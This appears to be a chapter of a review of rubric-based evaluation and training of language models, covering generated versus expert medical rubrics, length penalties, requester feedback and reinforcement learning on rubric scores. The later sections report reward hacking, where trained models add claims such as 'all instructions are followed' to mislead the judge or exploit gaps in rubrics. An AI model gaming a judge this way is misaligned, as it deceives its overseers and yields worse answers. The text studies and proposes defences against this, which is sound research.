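Rubrics that looked equally mediocre by the older measures are therefore useful for detecting responses that get worse, but they are poor guides to improvement. Opus 5's rubrics were a better target than Qwen's, and DeepSeek's were the best at detecting responses that failed the expert rubric.

The asymmetry may arise because a good response covers the obvious points, which both rubrics include. The expert's remaining criteria are points the responding model overlooked, and the model that wrote the rubric tends to overlook them too. The similarity ratings fit this explanation. Generated criteria that the response met had an average similarity of about 4.5 out of 9 to their closest expert criterion, compared with 3.5 for those it failed.

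However, some of the losses may come simply from deleting text. The easiest way to fail a criterion is to cut the passage that meets it, and the responses edited to fail the generated rubric kept only 42% of their length on average. Cutting 58% of a response at random might make it fail half or more of the expert criteria it had met. A control would delete the same amount of text without using a rubric and count the losses.

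In a gentler version of the test, the model edited the response for one generated criterion at a time. Making the response fail that criterion shortened it by only 8%, but at least one expert criterion also failed in 43% to 53% of cases. Satisfying a single missed criterion changed the result on an expert criterion in only 13% to 18% of cases. It is somewhat reassuring that the asymmetry remains with much less cutting. It also appeared with most of the other responding models, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20.

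*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) used the same benchmark and reported results more favourable to generated rubrics. A model revised responses using generated rubrics, and a separate judge graded them with the physicians' criteria. Responses improved more than when the model criticised its own work without a rubric, with the largest gains in accuracy and completeness. The results of the two experiments may differ because a free revision lets a model fix things the rubric doesn't name, while Skalnes and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edits. A weaker starting response would also leave more obvious gaps to fill, so an evaluator should run the editing test on responses from the model they intend to grade.

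### Whether length alone raises the score

A longer response has more chances to mention what a criterion requires. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question ranked by the same judge, controlling for which model wrote them and the order they appeared in. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, and up to 3 places better in longer conversations.

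A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that judges reward length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 between length and score within a question, for each of six judges. But the answers came from two models, one of which wrote about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, and their average scores were 0.875 and 0.868. If judges rewarded length itself, the second model should have scored higher. The researchers conclude that, within a question, an answer that covers more criteria is usually longer, and judges give credit for the coverage. All these answers were short, so the result may not hold for responses of several pages.

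Some benchmarks correct scores for length. *MDIA* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional subtracts 0.0000294 from a response's score for every character beyond 2,000, so a 5,000-character response loses about 0.09. *InclusionMed* explains that evaluators make this adjustment before averaging the grades and clip only the final mean.

The length penalty is small compared with what a criterion is worth. A response can add up to 1,700 characters, or several paragraphs, to meet a criterion carrying 5% of the positive points and still raise its score. So the penalty discourages padding but does little to discourage a model from covering everything a rubric might contain.

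A length penalty changes what developers aim for. MDIA's developers found that responses under 2,000 characters scored worst, averaging 0.47, because they left out content the criteria required. Responses of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The developers told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average response shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. This reduces the penalty by nearly 0.05, whether or not clinicians prefer the shorter answers.

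An evaluator can measure how response length affects scores instead of adopting a fixed penalty. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) collected concise, default and detailed responses to the same 406 clinical scenarios from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, estimated how much the score changed with length, and used the estimate to adjust the scores of ten models. It treats the adjusted scores as a check and not as a replacement, because a request for more detail changes the content as well as the length, and because an estimate from two models was applied to all ten.

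A cleaner test for a single rubric is to have a model lengthen a response without adding information, for example by restating points, and grade it again. If the score rises, some criterion is rewarding length itself. Comparing naturally short and long responses can't show this, because the long ones may score higher for covering more.

A uniform length penalty also adds a general scale to a rubric written for one request. It takes the same amount from a rambling reply to a quick question as from an equally long discharge summary that a doctor asked for in full. When the requester has given some sign of how long the answer should be, a criterion can reflect it, as the speaking-time criterion does for the cancelled project.

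### Asking the requester

None of these tests involves the person who made the request. The simplest way to include them is to show them the criteria and ask which they would remove and what they would add. If the person with the cancelled project has already spoken to the two newcomers privately, they might remove the criterion about the newcomers. The positive points then total 14 instead of 20, so Response A scores (10 + 4 − 8)/14 = 0.43 and Response B scores 10/14 = 0.71. Response B still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.29.

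There is little evidence on whether testing a rubric first helps. The closest study, *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026), tested a tool that helps people write their own rubrics and use them to revise a text. With help from a model, the user names criteria and describes several levels of performance for each. The model then grades the rubric on whether its criteria suit the task, its levels are distinct and its descriptions are clear. The user can ask the model why it gave a grade, why it didn't give a higher one, and how to reach that higher grade.

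Bai and colleagues had 36 people write rubrics for social media advertisements and students' speeches. A third used the tool, a third saw grades for their rubrics on fixed criteria without explanations, and a third received an overall score and a general comment. In another experiment, 48 people revised essays with equivalent kinds of help. People who used the tool produced higher-scoring rubrics and essays, and they found its feedback more helpful and closer to their own judgement.

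A language model gave those scores, partly using the same standards for a good rubric that it had used to coach the participants. The researchers compared the model's essay grades with those of human experts on 640 essays. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for the total score but only 0.52 for content. They made no such comparison for the rubrics. Participants also wrote for assigned topics, so no one could say whether a rubric captured what a requester wanted. Only the six people in a separate study, which had no comparison group, could choose their own kind of writing and refine the rubric as they used it.

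Users can apply the tool's standards to find vague criteria and overlapping levels, and rubrics written by outsiders need these checks just as much. The standards can't show that the criterion about counselling is unnecessary, so someone has to ask the requester, whose answer may depend on how the question is asked. People shown a list of sensible-looking criteria may approve all of them, because few people object to a speech that recommends counselling. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking requesters what they want before showing them the list, and by asking, for each criterion, whether they would reject an answer that failed it.

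A better test is to show the requester two responses, ask which they would use, and check whether the rubric gives that one the higher score. This takes a fair number of requests to be informative. If the rubrics match the requester's choice on 24 of 30 requests, the observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. To allow for criteria drift, the evaluator can then repeat the comparison with the requesters' amended criteria and new pairs of responses.

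## Training models on rubric scores

A bad criterion is harder to fix once a developer has trained a model on the scores. An evaluator can correct the criterion and recalculate the scores, but the model has already learned to meet it. Developers still find rubrics attractive for training. In mathematics and programming, software can check each answer and training can reward the correct ones. Rubrics extend this approach to requests that have no answer key.

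### From score to reward

The approach is called reinforcement learning. A model tries out answers, and training makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this loop to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same request.
2. A judge model (GPT-4o mini) grades each answer with the rubric for that request.
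3. The score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, becomes the answer's reward.
4. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each reward with the average for the group, then adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.
5. The model moves on to other requests.

The reward usually comes from the points formula. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a version that clips each answer's score. A speech that only invents a reason for the cancellation scores −0.40 and a blank one scores 0, but both get a reward of 0, so the model never learns that the first is worse.

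The two speeches about the cancelled project scored 0.30 and 0.80. Their average is 0.55, so training would make speeches like Response B more likely and speeches like Response A less likely. Suppose the rubric's author had misread the requester and given 8 points for explaining why the project was cancelled, instead of taking off 8 for inventing a reason. The positive points would then total 28. Response A would score 22/28 = 0.79 and Response B would score 16/28 = 0.57, so training would make speeches like Response A, with its invented budget cuts, more likely. In an evaluation, this mistake would put two speeches in the wrong order, but in training it would teach the model to invent reasons, and the model may do so even on unrelated requests.

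Mistakes that rubric writers keep repeating add up in training, while mistakes that push in different directions should partly cancel out over thousands of requests. If every nutrition rubric ruled out specific diets, as one dietitian's criterion did, the trained model would probably avoid writing ketogenic meal plans even for people who asked for them.

GRPO also changes which criteria matter, because it compares answers within a group. If all 16 speeches say early that the project is cancelled, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and has no effect on training, although it carries half the points. The model learns only from criteria that some of its answers meet and others don't, and a misread criterion can easily be one of them.

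### Gains on similar and on independent tests

A trained model that scores higher on rubrics like those used in training may be giving better answers or may only be better at satisfying rubrics. Other kinds of tests help tell which.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer for each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The researchers trained a model on a judge's rubric-based scores and, for comparison, trained the same model on scores from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points for each criterion.

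HealthBench is only partly independent of the training. Physicians wrote its criteria, but GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so any habit that this judge scores highly would raise both the training and test scores. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the 7% is more reliable evidence that the model improved. Gunjal and colleagues also trained a model on four fixed criteria: correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. It did worse than the models trained on criteria written for each question, much as the single general instruction did in *Health-SCORE*.

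A smaller experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Reward in training | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote from the question alone | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from the question and a reference answer | 35.9% |

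The last two rows are probably a tie, since apparently the same set-up as the last row scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. A good reference answer seems to give a model much of what an expert would put in the rubric. Rubrics generated without one were hardly better than comparing each answer with a reference.

Gunjal and colleagues print a training rubric that shows how an error can enter the reward. The rubric is for a question about how much bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis. One criterion requires the answer to explain that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, to avoid complications. Another, labeled "pitfall", reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection of metabolic acidosis". Gunjal and colleagues say that they word pitfall criteria as merits and give them a positive weight of 0.9, but this one describes a fault. A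 judge that applied it literally would award 0.9 for leaving out the warning, more than the 0.7 for the explanation that contains it. A judge that gives one overall mark is less likely to make this mistake, because of the "pitfall" label.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested a similar idea on 130,000 everyday requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each request, a large Qwen model read answers of varying quality, listed the ways an answer could fail, and turned them into a weighted checklist. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then wrote two answers to each request and was trained to prefer the one with the higher checklist score. Because it wrote no new answers during training, it had less opportunity to search for loopholes than a model trained with GRPO.

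The table compares this with other ways of choosing the better answer. The second, third and fifth rows use the same judge. Skywork is a reward model, a model trained on preferences between answers to give each one a single score.

| How the better answer was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
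| Judge's overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge's scores on four fixed qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Judge's scores on a checklist for the request | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved every result, and on all five tests they beat both general methods that used the same judge. The largest gains came on InFoBench and FollowBench, which check a list of requirements for each request, as the training did. The gain was only 1.3 points on IFEval, where programs check instructions about format. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge without a checklist prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4. Skywork did slightly better than the checklists on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, so the claim in the paper's title holds for following stated requirements but not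 for general preference. Checklists also identified the safer of two answers only 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduced the risk of misreading requests by having the same annotator write each request and its criteria. But these annotators were writing test cases. They avoided ambiguous requests and kept only those on which a model failed, so their criteria were probably clearer than those of someone who needs an answer and hasn't yet thought about what it should contain.

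The researchers trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on rubrics drafted by a model that had learned from thousands of human-written ones. The reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. The score rose from 51.4 to 58.1 on the AdvancedIF benchmark, which, like the reward, counts only answers that meet every criterion. It rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, another benchmark with human-written criteria for each request. On IFEval, the one independent test, the score went from 89.9 to 90.0, though there was little room for improvement.

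All-or-nothing rewards worked better than rewarding the share of criteria met, which scored only 53.6 on AdvancedIF. He and colleagues report 55.7 for a mixture of the two, but its three category scores average 52.8. Like Maloo's mandatory criteria, an all-or-nothing reward stops a model from offsetting an important failure with easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes this weakness of the points formula. But a misreading of the request does more harm when the reward is all-or-nothing. If a rubric for the cancelled project required a reason, only speeches that made one up would earn any reward.

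### Drafted rubrics and physicians' corrections

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether having experts correct the rubrics before training is worthwhile. They collected 7,034 real medical questions, each with two answers. Three physicians chose the better answer to each question, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric from the question, the two answers and the majority's choice. One physician then suggested corrections and another checked them, and they repeated this until they agreed. The work took 632 physician hours, or about five minutes per question.

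The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the drafts and then separately on the corrected rubrics.

| Test | Before training | Drafted rubrics | Corrected rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| LLMEval-Med, reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 15.0 | 34.9 | 39.7 |

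On HealthBench, the drafts raised the score by 6.3 points and the corrections added another 4.1. On its harder questions, the drafts raised it by 16 points and the corrections added only 1.7. The drafts helped more than one might expect, since Skalnes and colleagues found that satisfying generated criteria helps responses meet few additional expert criteria. One likely reason is that such a small model misses many of the obvious points in a generated rubric.

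Other physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but they are the same kind of criteria as those used in training. Arena-Hard is a more independent test because its requests are general and its judge compares answers without a medical rubric. Training on the rubrics that experts had corrected gave better results there too, but worse results on safety and ethics.

Many of the questions came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two models the same question and vote for the better answer. The researchers therefore knew which answers many of the users preferred, but they replaced those votes with the physicians' majority vote. Each physician agreed with the original labels on only 60% to 64% of the questions. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of the questions, which means that two physicians agreed on about 70% on average. There is a good reason for the replacement, since a patient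 may well prefer a reassuring answer that a doctor knows to be wrong. But the gains show that the model moved towards what physicians wanted, and nobody trained a second model on the users' votes for comparison.

### Points without a better answer

A model can earn more points by misleading the judge. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which sometimes misled the judge. The researchers trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against self-evaluation and other odd additions, and one against answers that break off early. In the checklist study, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist that the response must address the request directly and suit its context.

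A perfect judge wouldn't prevent the other kind of exploitation, which uses faults in the rubric. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give two examples of poor answers that earn full marks from a generated rubric:

- An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the error costs nothing. The author omitted a criterion.
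- An answer explains convergence wrongly. The rubric has a criterion for the definition but doesn't say what a correct one contains, so the judge accepts it. The author underspecified a criterion.

Anyone who reads the answer about Paris would spot the mistake, but nobody reads most of the answers during training. If an answer loses no points for placing Paris in Asia, training won't discourage that mistake, and it will encourage any error that happens to accompany a higher score.

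*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much judgments based on a rubric can differ from judgments of general quality. The researchers trained a model on medical rubrics with a strong judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with the untrained model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they compared the answers on five general qualities instead. The two methods must therefore have picked opposite winners on at least 64% of the prompts. The judges could have been wrong without the rubric, for instance if they undervalued a medical detail that it required, but a disagreement this large is a strong reason to read the answers.

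*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check that developers can run during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. Because both judges use the same rubric, this check wouldn't catch the answer about Paris, but a comparison without the rubric might.

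Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to repair the rubric before training starts. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task, such as the one about Paris. A judge that hasn't seen the rubric confirms that the answer has a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric, and the software accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails a criterion and a reviewing model finds the valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

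The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics drafted directly from the request and 74.0% for the best other method. The average number of criteria on one set of tests rose only from 4.4 to 4.7. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

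Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 WildChat requests. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard figures are adjusted for length and for style.

| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 28.9 | 53.5 | 28.9 |
| Drafted from the request | 30.2 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
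| Attacked and repaired | 33.6 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

None of these tests uses the training rubrics, and physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Hard, so the modest gains probably reflect better answers. The HealthBench Hard scores are much higher than those in *ClinAlign* partly because Yang, Zhang and colleagues clipped negative scores to zero before averaging. They didn't measure how much the model exploits its rubrics, so they describe the results as indirect evidence that it does so less.

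The repair depends on a model identifying answers that fail the requester. For the cancelled project, the model might write the brief, cruel speech that mocks the newcomers' position. The original four criteria would give that speech full marks, and the repaired rubric would then require some respect. The model would have more trouble catching a speech that invents a plausible reason for the cancellation. The same model acts as attacker, judge and reviewer, so if it rates budget cuts as a sensible thing to mention, it won't flag the invention in any of those roles.
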